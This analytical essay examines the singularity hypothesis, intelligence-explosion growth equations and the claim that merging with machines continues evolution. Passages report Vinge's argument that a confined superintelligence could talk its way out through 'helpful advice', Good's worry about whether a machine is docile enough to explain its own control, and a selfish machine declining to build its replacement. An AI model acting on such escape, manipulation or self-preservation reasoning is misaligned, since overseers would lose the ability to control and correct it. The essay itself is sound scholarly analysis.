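# The singularity hypothesis and the claim that merging with machines continues biological evolution

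## The two claims and the terms they use

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that machines able to improve their own design will quickly become far more intelligent than humans, and that this will fundamentally change human affairs. The term "singularity" goes back to a conversation with John von Neumann that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958. They had discussed how accelerating technology seemed to be approaching a "singularity" in history, past which human life could not continue in its familiar form. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism in which machines design better machines, and he called the result an intelligence explosion. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the term "singularity" in a 1993 essay. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2009) quotes Ulam, Good and Vinge and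 reviews the mathematical models that later writers proposed.

A second claim, often made alongside the first, is that humans joining with machines (merger) or giving way to them (succession) is the next stage of biological evolution. A person can accept either claim and reject the other, because the singularity hypothesis is about how fast and how far machine ability will grow, while the evolutionary claim is about what kind of process merger or succession would be.

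An intelligence explosion and a merger with machines could each happen without the other. If AI systems took over all the work of designing their successors and within a few years outclassed people in every intellectual field, while people went on living in unaltered bodies and raising children as before, there would be an explosion but no merger. A merger could happen even if no machine ever designed a better one and machine ability stopped rising at some fixed level, provided that over many generations people came to depend on machine partners from birth, until neither could persist without the other. The biologist Paul Rainey discusses roughly this second kind of joining in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023). It depends on what offspring inherit and does not require an explosion.

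People conflate the two claims partly because "singularity" can refer to either. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for a London think tank, Eden (2016) found that writers use the word for two very different scenarios. In one, usually presented as a threat, superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains) arises in software. In the other, usually presented as a promise, it arises in "posthumans" whose biology has merged with technology.

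### Three meanings of "singularity"

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, divided ideas about the singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

*Accelerating change* is the view that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the past century is a poor guide to how much change the next will bring. The strong form holds that this acceleration follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, which forecasters can use to predict when a given technology will arrive. Yudkowsky's main example of an advocate is the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil.

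The second school, which he associates with Vinge, concerns a *limit to prediction*. It holds that humans have produced all technical progress so far, and that a world shaped by greater intelligences would differ in kind from anything people have known. The strong form adds that such a world is absolutely unpredictable, on the grounds that a person would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move. The chess example doesn't support so strong a claim, because a spectator who cannot foresee a single move can still safely predict who will win.

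The *intelligence explosion* is the feedback loop that Good described. Minds produce technology, so if technology can produce better minds, each gain makes the next easier to reach. In the strong form, this works like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement leading on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, until the process reaches physical limits. The singularity hypothesis is a claim of this third kind.

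Yudkowsky observed that the schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. For example, someone who extends today's curve of computer power to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people, assumes that the future after that point is predictable and that the new machines will not speed the curve up. The schools also differ in their evidence. Long records of population, output or invention bear on accelerating change, but Sandberg points out that they can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion, which need not grow out of an existing trend.

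Sandberg counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature, including the moment when progress stops speeding up and starts to slow, which is nearly the opposite of the usual sense. Some critics want to drop the word. Eden reports that accounts disagree about a singularity's causes and timescale, whether it is an event or a period, and whether the superintelligence would be a machine or a descendant of ours. He says this lack of consensus raised doubts about whether the notion is coherent, but answers that careful accounts share three elements: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. The lack of consensus is a stronger objection to arguments for "the singularity" that don't specify which one they mean than to the hypothesis as stated above. The terms "quickly" and "far more intelligent" in that hypothesis are still vague, and there is no agreed unit of intelligence that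 would make them more precise.

### The growth law

Much of the dispute about an explosion turns on one equation:

dI/dt = c × I^k

I is the level of machine intelligence, or of any other quantity that contributes to its own growth, and dI/dt is the rate at which it rises. The constant c scales that rate, and the exponent k determines how strongly the present level affects it. Doubling I multiplies the rate by 2^k, which is about 1.4 when k = 0.5, 2 when k = 1 and 4 when k = 2.

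Let I = 1 at the start and c = 0.1 a year. All three cases then begin at the same speed.

| Years elapsed | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | no finite value |

The difference comes from how long each doubling takes. With k = 0.5 the solution is I = (1 + 0.05t)², and each doubling takes longer than the last, about 8 years for the first and 12 for the second. With k = 1 growth is exponential, I = e^(0.1t), and every doubling takes 6.9 years. With k = 2 the solution is I = 1/(1 − 0.1t). The first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5, the third 1.25, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to ten years. Mathematicians call the point where the curve goes to infinity a singularity.

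Any k above 1 produces such a point, at 1/(c(k − 1)) years when I starts at 1. For k = 1.1 the point is a hundred years away, and after ten years I has reached only 2.87, against 2.72 for the plain exponential. Two processes with very different futures can therefore look similar for a decade, and measurements of intelligence are far too rough to distinguish them. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this point about borderline cases in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He also shows that the division into three regimes holds only if the rate is a power of I. For example, if the rate is proportional to I × log I, growth is faster than any exponential, but I never becomes infinite in finite time.

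The singularity hypothesis does not require a real machine to become infinitely intelligent. Computers use matter and energy, any region contains only a finite amount of both, and each round of improvement takes time. Reaching an infinite value by a fixed date would require infinitely many rounds, so their length would have to shrink towards zero. Ord thinks it very unlikely that designers, human or artificial, could shorten them without limit. Some measures can become infinite without the system being infinitely intelligent. If a system stops making errors, its average time between errors becomes infinite, but its success rate only reaches 100%.

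Around 1960 Heinz von Foerster fitted world population to a divergent model, a curve of the form C/(T − t), which is the growth law with k = 2. The curve fitted past data well and reached infinity in 2026. According to the essay *1960: The Year the Singularity Was*, von Foerster's exact date of Friday 13 November was mostly a joke. Sandberg notes that population has departed from the curve since 1970.

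The curve was still useful. It described a long stretch of history in which more people meant faster growth, and it showed that some other pattern had to take over before the date at which it reached infinity. Sandberg compares this to the singularities in theories of gravity, which physicists read as signs of where a theory stops applying. A growth model of AI can be useful in the same way. If k exceeds 1 over some range, the model gives the shape of the rise within that range and a date by which some limit must interfere. It cannot give the level at which the rise will stop, and if that level were just above human ability, very little of the hypothesis would hold.

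The hypothesis also does not require k to be greater than 1. With k = 1 and c = 10 a year, intelligence would grow exponentially, doubling every 25 days.

The value of k also depends on the scale used to measure I, so it is meaningful only when that scale is stated. In Ord's example, chess computers have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating of players. Because Elo is logarithmic, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially over the same period.

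### Four senses of "evolution"

The word "evolution" in the evolutionary claim is also ambiguous. In its loosest sense it means change over time, as when astronomers speak of the evolution of a galaxy. Some singularity writers rely on this sense. Eden describes the work of the physicist Eric Chaisson, who traces the rate at which energy flows through a given mass across galaxies, living things, societies and aeroplanes, and treats its rise as a single evolutionary process. But galaxies leave no offspring, and aeroplanes do not descend from them. The rise is a pattern across very different things, and the pattern alone does not identify a common cause.

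*Evolution by natural selection* is a much more definite idea. The formulation that Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. According to Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, a population evolves while three conditions hold:

1. Its members differ in form, function or behaviour.
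2. Members with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. These differences in success are heritable, so that the offspring of successful parents tend to be successful too.

Biologists often call these the Darwinian conditions: variation, differences in reproductive success that depend on it, and heredity. Selection can occur without a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Selection can also occur without cells. Lewontin describes experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues, who put RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, into a test tube with its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced variants, some of which replicated faster than the original. One variant resisted a chemical that slows copying. Without the chemical, both this variant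 and the original doubled every minute. With it, the variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. At those rates, and with ingredients to spare, an even mixture would hold about 42,000 resistant molecules for each original one after an hour. Before any molecule could serve as a template for its own copies, there was chemical change but no reproduction, and so no heredity or selection.

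*Cultural and technological evolution* is change in the techniques, tools and institutions that people learn from one another. An early example is the shift from the simple flaked stones of the Oldowan tradition to the worked hand-axes of the Acheulean. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) includes this shift among the cases that researchers now analyse with tools from evolutionary theory. Unlike genes, techniques can be inherited from teachers, rivals and strangers as well as parents. Much of the variation is also designed. An engineer proposes a new wing because she expects it to fly better, and discards most bad ideas before building anything, whereas a mutation arises whether or not it would help its bearer. In the essay that Sandberg quotes, Vinge argued that humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than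 natural selection because they can run such "what if" trials in their heads.

Designed variation does not rule out natural selection. Lewontin named no mechanism of inheritance and expressly allowed a cultural one, so his conditions for natural selection can hold if people copy some designs more than others because of how they perform. But designs can also improve steadily without selection, as when a firm rebuilds its only machine every year on better principles. So when Kurzweil calls technology a continuation of biological evolution, it matters how much of the improvement comes from foresight and how much from differences in copying.

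A *major transition* is a rare event in evolution. In *The major evolutionary transitions*, Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1995) used the idea to explain how some lineages became more complex, although they saw "no theoretical reason to expect" this. They argued that certain steps changed how life stores and transmits information. In many of these steps, units that had reproduced on their own afterwards reproduced only as parts of a larger whole. The standard example is the cell with a nucleus, which most likely began as a union of a bacterium and an archaeal host cell that had each lived and reproduced independently.

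The original list had eight entries, and critics objected that they did not belong together. The last entry, the step from primate to human societies through language, brought a new way to pass on information. But as *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025) recounts, it did not turn free-living individuals into parts of a higher-level individual. Biologists now distinguish changes in information systems from transitions in individuality, and Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, treats them as two dimensions of one theory. In a transition in individuality, entities that used to reproduce separately become parts of one new reproducing unit. The parts may be alike, as with the cells of an animal, or unlike, as with the bacterium and its host.

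The union need not be perfect. In a cancer, as Lewontin notes, some cells multiply faster than their neighbours and crowd them out, so selection among the parts continues within the whole and can work against it. Close dependence alone is therefore weak evidence of a transition. Researchers still dispute whether human societies have gone through a transition or are going through one now. Carmel and colleagues' collection on the subject ends with a paper by Daniel McShea that gives four reasons for doubt.

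The Darwinian conditions raise four questions for anyone who says that merger or succession continues evolution: what varies, what reproduces, what is inherited, and what is selected? The answers are easy for Spiegelman's test tube, where the RNA sequence varies, the molecule reproduces with the enzyme's help, the copy inherits the sequence, and selection favours fast copying. A galaxy does not meet the conditions because it does not reproduce. Stone tools are a harder case because a hand-axe does not make other hand-axes. People reproduce, and techniques reproduce in a different sense when a pupil learns them. Selection may act on the technique, the toolmaker or the whole group, and what benefits one may not benefit the others. Humans joined to machines raise the same difficulty, and the machines themselves might also leave copies.

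## Good's argument and its reconstruction by Chalmers

I. J. Good worked on the idea of an intelligence explosion for several years before the paper that made it famous. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he wrote that once people had a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought this could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

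Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how people might reach that point. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times as much, but one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was constructed and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that this would all happen in 1978.

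### The argument of 1965

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, is mostly about how brains represent meaning and how a machine might do the same. The argument for an explosion takes up only a few sentences:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
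3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first two steps establish that the machine designs better than any person does. If people built it, and if designing better means being able to produce a more intelligent machine, then it can produce a machine more intelligent than itself. For the process to continue past that second machine, Good needs the unstated premise that a better designer can always design something better still. The premise would be false if better designers only reached the same design sooner or more cheaply, because nothing better was possible or within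 their reach. Even if the premise is true, there would be no explosion if each machine improved on the last by only a tiny amount or took a century to do it.

Good's definition is also stricter than his argument requires. A machine that surpassed people only at designing machines would be enough to start the process.

The condition in the fifth step applies only to the claim about the last invention. An explosion could start from a machine that nobody controlled, but people would then still need further inventions. The condition is also hard to check. People would depend on the machine to tell them how to control it, and they could trust its advice only if it was already docile. Its successors would have to be docile too, and Good expected machines to design all of them.

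Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes the condition and doubts that anyone could meet it. He says a machine of the kind Good describes would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also rejects locking it up. A prisoner whose jailers thought a million times more slowly, he argues, could probably come up with "helpful advice" over some years of the prisoner's own time that would incidentally lead to release. He considers built-in rules no more promising, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and competition would favour machines without them.

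Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but they did not. His guess about its design has held up better. He expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are very large artificial neural networks.

### Vinge's four routes

Good wrote about machines, but Vinge named four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users would count as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

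The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his forecast on the steady progress of hardware over the preceding decades. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because a colleague had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising results within thirty years.

By October 2026, the earlier date had proved correct and the later one was still about four years away. AI systems now do as well as specialists on many tests of intellectual work. But people still direct the research that produces new systems, and there is no agreement that any machine surpasses humans in all areas. Vinge's forecast, unlike Good's, has therefore not failed, though it still could.

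Vinge also described what would happen if he was wrong. Some researchers suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the hardware of 1993 might be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Engineers would then fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, so hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s, leaving powerful computers but no runaway improvement.

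Vinge called the routes through networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification. He thought they were probably much easier than pure AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. His proposals included chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, electrodes in the optic nerve, and experiments that would give the developing brains of animal embryos access to simulated neural structures. He considered any improvement in people's access to information to be in some sense an increase over natural intelligence, and thought a PhD with a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. By that standard, working with a chatbot is also Intelligence Amplification, so the success of AI software since then does not show that Vinge picked the wrong route.

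The merger in these proposals is mostly cognitive, with person and machine thinking through a problem together, and is physical only where it involves electrodes or implants. Vinge supported it with evolutionary precedents, citing the biologist Lynn Margulis's argument that mutualism, cooperation that benefits both partners, is the great driving force in evolution. But he did not say what in a human-computer team would reproduce or what its offspring would inherit, so the precedent is only an analogy.

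Such a partnership might also be temporary. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter argues that a biological brain has bounded capacity, so only the artificial part of an augmented person could grow explosively. That part would come to dominate until the brain was superfluous. If he is right, the merger that amplification begins would eventually lead to something close to machines succeeding humans.

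### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers put Good's reasoning into a form in which critics would have to say which step they rejected. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a paper that also asks what place humans could have afterwards, distinguishes three levels. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

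1. People will create AI before long, unless a defeater intervenes.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, with the same proviso.
4. So, barring defeaters, superintelligence will arrive within a few centuries or so.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers chose these generous periods to make the premises easier to defend. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a decision to stop would be a defeater. A law of nature that made superintelligence impossible would not be one, because the capacity would never have existed. Without this restriction, the argument would show only that there will be superintelligence unless something prevents it.

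Chalmers supports premise 1 mainly by appealing to brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the result would be AI. Because he measures intelligence entirely by behaviour, the premise could still be true even if an emulation lacked consciousness or real understanding.

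Premise 2 requires an *extendible method*, a way of producing intelligence that people can improve to produce greater intelligence. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible, since parents cannot have more intelligent children just by getting better at reproducing. A training procedure would be extendible if engineers could produce more capable systems by giving it a better learning rule.

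The support for premise 1 does not fit premise 2 very well. Someone could copy a brain without understanding it, and would then have a machine with human-level intelligence but no idea how to make it more intelligent. They could run the copy faster, but Chalmers stipulates that an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his response to 26 commentaries, he suggests that understanding could come after the emulation, because researchers could experiment on an emulated brain far more easily than on a living one. That is plausible, but premise 2 then depends on the success of a further research programme.

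The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replies that premise 2 requires only a method that can go from the human level to somewhat above it, after which the machines take over the work.

### The induction and the size of each gain

Chalmers supports premise 3 by restating Good's argument as a mathematical induction, which establishes a first case and then shows that each case leads to the next. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, and let AIₙ₊₁ be a system that AIₙ creates and that is more intelligent than AIₙ by at least a fixed positive amount δ. The key step is that if AIₙ exists, there will be an AIₙ₊₁, absent defeaters. Repeated increases of at least δ will eventually cover any finite difference in intelligence, including the difference between AI₁ and AI++.

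Chalmers derives the key step from his *proportionality thesis*, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. This is a more exact version of the premise Good left out. The thesis implies that a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can design a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than itself.

Suppose the first designer scores 100 on some scale. The table compares a gain that stays at 10 per cent with one that starts at 10 per cent and halves each time.

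| Generation | Gain stays at 10% | Gain halves each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 |
| 25 | 1,083.5 | 121.4 |

If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, intelligence doubles about every seven generations and eventually passes any level. If the gain instead halves each generation, every machine still designs a better one, as Good said it would, but intelligence that starts at 100 never passes about 121.4. The gains of 10, 5, 2.5 per cent and so on add up to 20 per cent, and compounding raises the total to about 21.4. So there might be no explosion even if every machine could design a better one.

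The level at which the scores settle depends heavily on how quickly the gains shrink. If each gain were nine-tenths of the one before, instead of half, the scores would level off at about 265. Whether that amounted to superintelligence would depend on what the scale measured.

McDermott also raised this objection, noting that a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit. Chalmers replies that his definitions exclude such a series because each increase must be at least δ. This is correct, but it doesn't make real machines any more likely to keep improving by that much. If δ is 10 points, the second machine in the right-hand column gains only 5.5, so it does not qualify as AI₂ and the sequence stops at AI₁. The definition keeps the induction valid but leaves the whole dispute to the key step, which Chalmers acknowledges critics may still question.

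Steps of at least δ also do not guarantee speed. Raising a score from 100 to 1,000 takes 90 steps of 10 points, or 25 steps of 10 per cent. If each step took two years, the first route would take 180 years and the second 50. Both would reach a very high score, but only the second might do so "within decades", and neither looks much like an explosion.

A second process, the *speed explosion*, could shorten the time this takes. In an argument that Chalmers traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985, computing speed doubles every two years while humans design the machines. Once machines take over the design, each doubling takes two years of their own time. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes one calendar year, then six months, then three months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years. If each generation were also 10 per cent more intelligent, speed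 and intelligence would both pass every finite level within that time.

This arithmetic assumes a great deal, because by the twenty-fifth generation the machines would have less than four seconds to design, build and start up their successor. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out continuing forever, but he claims that human thought is probably nowhere near the physical limits, so machines could go far beyond it before the process stopped.

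Some readers, including the economist Robin Hanson, found the conclusion too weak to matter. Hanson pointed out that human intelligence is already rising, since IQ scores have gone up by about three points a decade and culture keeps developing. He argued that these trends would also lead to AI++ if they continued. Chalmers replied that three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which is at best AI+, and that predicting superintelligence within centuries is a much stronger claim than predicting it eventually. Much of the conclusion's content therefore comes from its time limits, but the proportionality thesis doesn't specify a timescale.

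### What could stop the sequence

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into three groups. Obstacles in the first two would make a premise false, and only the third contains defeaters in his strict sense.

*Structural obstacles* concern what designs are possible and how designers reach them. There might be an upper limit to intelligence. Humans might be just short of the ability needed to start the process. Returns might diminish, as in the right-hand column of the table. Or designers might get stuck at a local maximum, a design that no small change improves even though a much better one exists. For example, a team that only adjusts an aircraft's propeller will never arrive at a jet engine.

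These obstacles are damaging only if they take effect before machines have got far beyond the human level.

*Correlation obstacles* arise because intelligence may not be a single thing. Chalmers first assumes a measure that gives every system an intelligence value, and later tries to do without it. His argument then requires a capacity that amplifies itself, such as skill at designing systems that have the same skill, and other capacities that matter to people must increase along with it. If the link is weak, the explosion could be confined to one narrow ability. Machines might become extraordinarily good at writing software that writes software, for example, while hardly improving at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty. Good's definition avoids this problem only by requiring superiority in every intellectual activity from the start.

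*Manifestation obstacles* leave the capacity intact but prevent anyone from using it. Some are circumstances, such as a disaster or a shortage of resources. Prinz (2013) thought the most serious problem for the argument was that human life might end long before anyone created a singularity. Chalmers can concede this, since he claims only that there will be a singularity if nothing like that happens.

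Other defeaters are motivational, since either people or the machines might decide not to continue. Good saw in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for instance by becoming larger. That solves the problem only if the machine regards the improved version as itself. Hutter agrees with Chalmers that disinclination is the most likely defeater, though neither considers it very likely.

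People might also prevent the process by law. Vinge thought this would fail, because every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. His argument depends on bans being partial and hard to enforce, so it hardly applies to a technology that needs rare equipment which a few governments could monitor.

### Hutter on speed and measurement

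Hutter accepts most of what Chalmers says, including the view that a singularity is a serious possibility. He asks what it would mean for intelligence, rather than computing power, to explode, and works through the question by imagining a society of intelligent programs inside a computer.

First, suppose that the computer's owners keep doubling its speed, so that the programs and their simulated surroundings run faster together. The programs would notice no change unless they had a window onto the outside world, which would appear to slow down. People outside would see the programs speed up until no one could follow them, but the programs would be no more intelligent than before.

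The result changes if only part of the system speeds up. An agent that runs faster than its environment has more time to think about each observation, so its decisions should improve, but it can probably learn only so much from a fixed amount of information. An agent in a faster environment receives more information for each action and can decide better if it has the computing power to process it. If extra computing power is instead used to run more programs at the same speed, no individual would improve, although the society as a whole might become more capable. Hutter considers an intelligence explosion implausible with fixed computing power, even if the programs keep improving their algorithms.

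Vinge had made a related distinction between *weak superhumanity*, a human-level mind running fast, and *strong superhumanity*, a mind of a better kind. He asked whether a thousand years of life as a dog would produce even one human insight.

Speed can still matter a lot to those outside. If a uniformly accelerated society does a century of medical research in a week of outside time, its members experience an ordinary century, but outside hospitals get a hundred years of new treatments in that week. The singularity hypothesis predicts a fundamental change in human affairs, and a speed explosion could cause one if its results reached the outside world. Research that has to wait for a cell culture to grow or a patient to recover would gain much less.

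Hutter also argues that the question "can intelligence explode?" has no clear answer without a measure of intelligence. His preferred measure defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score is its average expected performance across all possible environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily, and falls between 0 and 1. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that makes optimal decisions but that no computer can fully implement. Intelligence on this scale has an upper bound, so at face value an explosion is impossible.

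In noughts and crosses, a player who never loses is as good as anyone can be, however fast an opponent thinks. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line to the end of the game. Players can keep getting closer to it, but their progress has a ceiling. In Hutter's example, perfect play has an intelligence of I = 1. Replacing I with 1/(1 − I) turns scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 10, 100 and 1,000, so shrinking gains become tenfold increases. Hutter finds the original scale more natural for chess, but he notes that a tiny advantage on it might be decisive in close competition.

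A bounded scale causes a problem for Chalmers's induction, which adds at least δ to the score at every step. Suppose that the maximum score is 1, δ is 0.01 and the first AI+ scores 0.5. After at most 50 steps the score reaches 1 and there can be no next machine, so the key step does not hold for every n. Chalmers can reply that he needs only enough steps to reach AI++. Whether there is room for those steps depends on where humans are on the scale. If a mouse scored 0.1 and the most intelligent human 0.4, AI++ would begin at 0.7 and there would be room for it. But if they scored 0.2 and 0.7, AI++ would begin at 1.2, which is above the maximum. These scores are invented, because nobody has measured either species in this way. Hutter doubts that humans are near the top but says he cannot rule it out.

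Chalmers has answers to much of this. His premises treat speed and intelligence as separate, so the uniformly accelerated society is not a counterexample to them. He also does not need a perfect measure of intelligence. When the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be biased towards human abilities, Chalmers replied that such a measure would still capture something people care about, so explosive growth in it would be enormously significant. The same reply works for a single capacity, such as scientific discovery. If machines became vastly better at it, the consequences would be huge whatever a general scale showed.

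This reply makes the argument easier to test, but it gives Chalmers more to prove. He has to show that having more of whichever capacity he picks lets a system produce proportionately more of that capacity, over a range wide enough to matter. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in an article for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, complained that Chalmers had refused in a talk to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them by comparison with humans and mice, but it gives no scale for measuring whether the gains stay proportional.

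Chalmers thought the proportionality thesis was perhaps the most promising point of attack, and he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators focused on it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the returns on reinvested intelligence as an open question and asks each side to state what returns it expects, so that historical evidence can count against those expectations. Nick Bostrom proposed an equation for the rate of improvement. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argued that neither Bostrom nor Chalmers had given enough evidence for the growth they assumed.

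## Bostrom's rate equation and the growth models that followed

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the speed of improvement as a fraction:

dI/dt = O / R

I is the system's intelligence. O is *optimization power*, the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. R is *recalcitrance*, the design effort needed per unit of added intelligence. If 100 units of effort a month raise a system's score by 5 points a month, its recalcitrance is 20. Doubling the effort raises the rate to 10 points a month, but if recalcitrance also doubles, the rate stays at 5.

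The equation can't produce a forecast without assumptions about how O and R will change as the system improves. Nobody can measure recalcitrance separately, so its value is whatever makes the two sides agree. Bostrom calls the expression merely qualitative until someone specifies how to quantify its terms.

Bostrom divides the effort into shares from the system itself, the project that builds it and the rest of the world. The system's share is small at first. At a point he calls the *crossover*, it exceeds the other two combined, and from then on any gain in the system's ability adds noticeably to the effort that produces the next gain.

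### Constant and falling recalcitrance

Suppose first that recalcitrance is a constant k, and that the system supplies all the effort and puts all its intelligence into improving itself, so that O = I. Then dI/dt = I/k, so intelligence grows exponentially as I = A × e^(t/k), where A is the starting level, and doubles every 0.69k. If k is one year, each doubling takes a little over eight months, and if k is one minute, about 42 seconds. Bostrom thought doubling times of seconds were possible in some scenarios.

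In his second case, recalcitrance falls as the system improves. Before the crossover, outside effort is a constant c and the system doubles in capacity every 18 months, which Bostrom took to be roughly the historical rate for hardware and software combined. Steady effort produces exponential growth only if R = 1/I, because then dI/dt = c × I. At the crossover the system's own effort equals c, and if recalcitrance keeps falling in the same way, the equation becomes:

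dI/dt = (c + I) × I

The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18, the one after it 4.7 months and the third 2.7. The infinite series of doubling times adds up to exactly 18 months, so I goes to infinity 18 months after the crossover. Once I is much larger than c, the equation is approximately dI/dt = I², the growth law with an exponent of 2.

The most important assumption here is that outside effort stayed constant while capacity doubled every 18 months. If effort had doubled at the same rate, the same record would imply constant recalcitrance, and the model would give exponential growth, which does not reach infinity in finite time. If effort had grown faster than capacity, recalcitrance would have been rising. A record of past improvement therefore supports the second case only alongside a record of the effort behind it, which Bostrom did not supply. Thorstad also disputes the assumed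 doubling time.

Bostrom had separate reasons to expect low recalcitrance around the human level. One was a possible hardware overhang, meaning that enough computers might already exist to run huge numbers of copies of the first human-level program. Another was a possible content overhang. If a machine reached human-level reasoning before it had read much, it could absorb a great library within weeks and then know more than any person. He concluded that the transition from human level to superintelligence was more likely to take days, months or a few years than decades, though he did not rule out a slower one.

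A commenter in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, part of an online reading group on the book, found this case weak because both overhangs are one-off gains that had probably been used up already. The point about content has become stronger since then, because developers now train language models on much of the internet long before they match people at research. Without the overhangs, the argument for a fast transition rests mainly on growth in effort.

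The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that Bostrom treated intelligence as a well-defined quantity with a single value. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, points out that Bostrom called his equations "intended for illustration only" and considered the single dimension inessential. This answers Davis's objection, but it also means that the 18 months are not a forecast. Economists' research models keep the same feedback but replace intelligence and recalcitrance with quantities that people can at least try to measure.

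### The research-production model

The newer models look at software. A program's efficiency can double in a plain sense, when it does the same job with half the computing power. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI systems took over all software research while the stock of computers stayed fixed. The report, published by the research organisation Forethought, calls runaway progress under those conditions a *software intelligence explosion*. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, set out the underlying growth equation, which economists had developed for research in general. With computing power fixed and the constants left out, it reduces to:

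dA/dt = A^(1 − b) × L^a

A is the efficiency of AI software and L is research labour. The exponent b measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. With b = 0.5, software that is four times as efficient grows at half the percentage rate, if the number of researchers stays the same. The exponent a measures how much extra labour helps. With a = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work and all of them share the same computers.

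While humans do the research, the growth rate of L depends little on A. The percentage growth of A then settles at a/b times that of L. This ratio, r = a/b, is the returns to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is 1.2 and research labour grows by 10 per cent a year, efficiency grows by about 12 per cent a year.

Once AI systems do the research, L depends on A. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Putting L = A into the equation gives:

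dA/dt = A^(1 + a − b)

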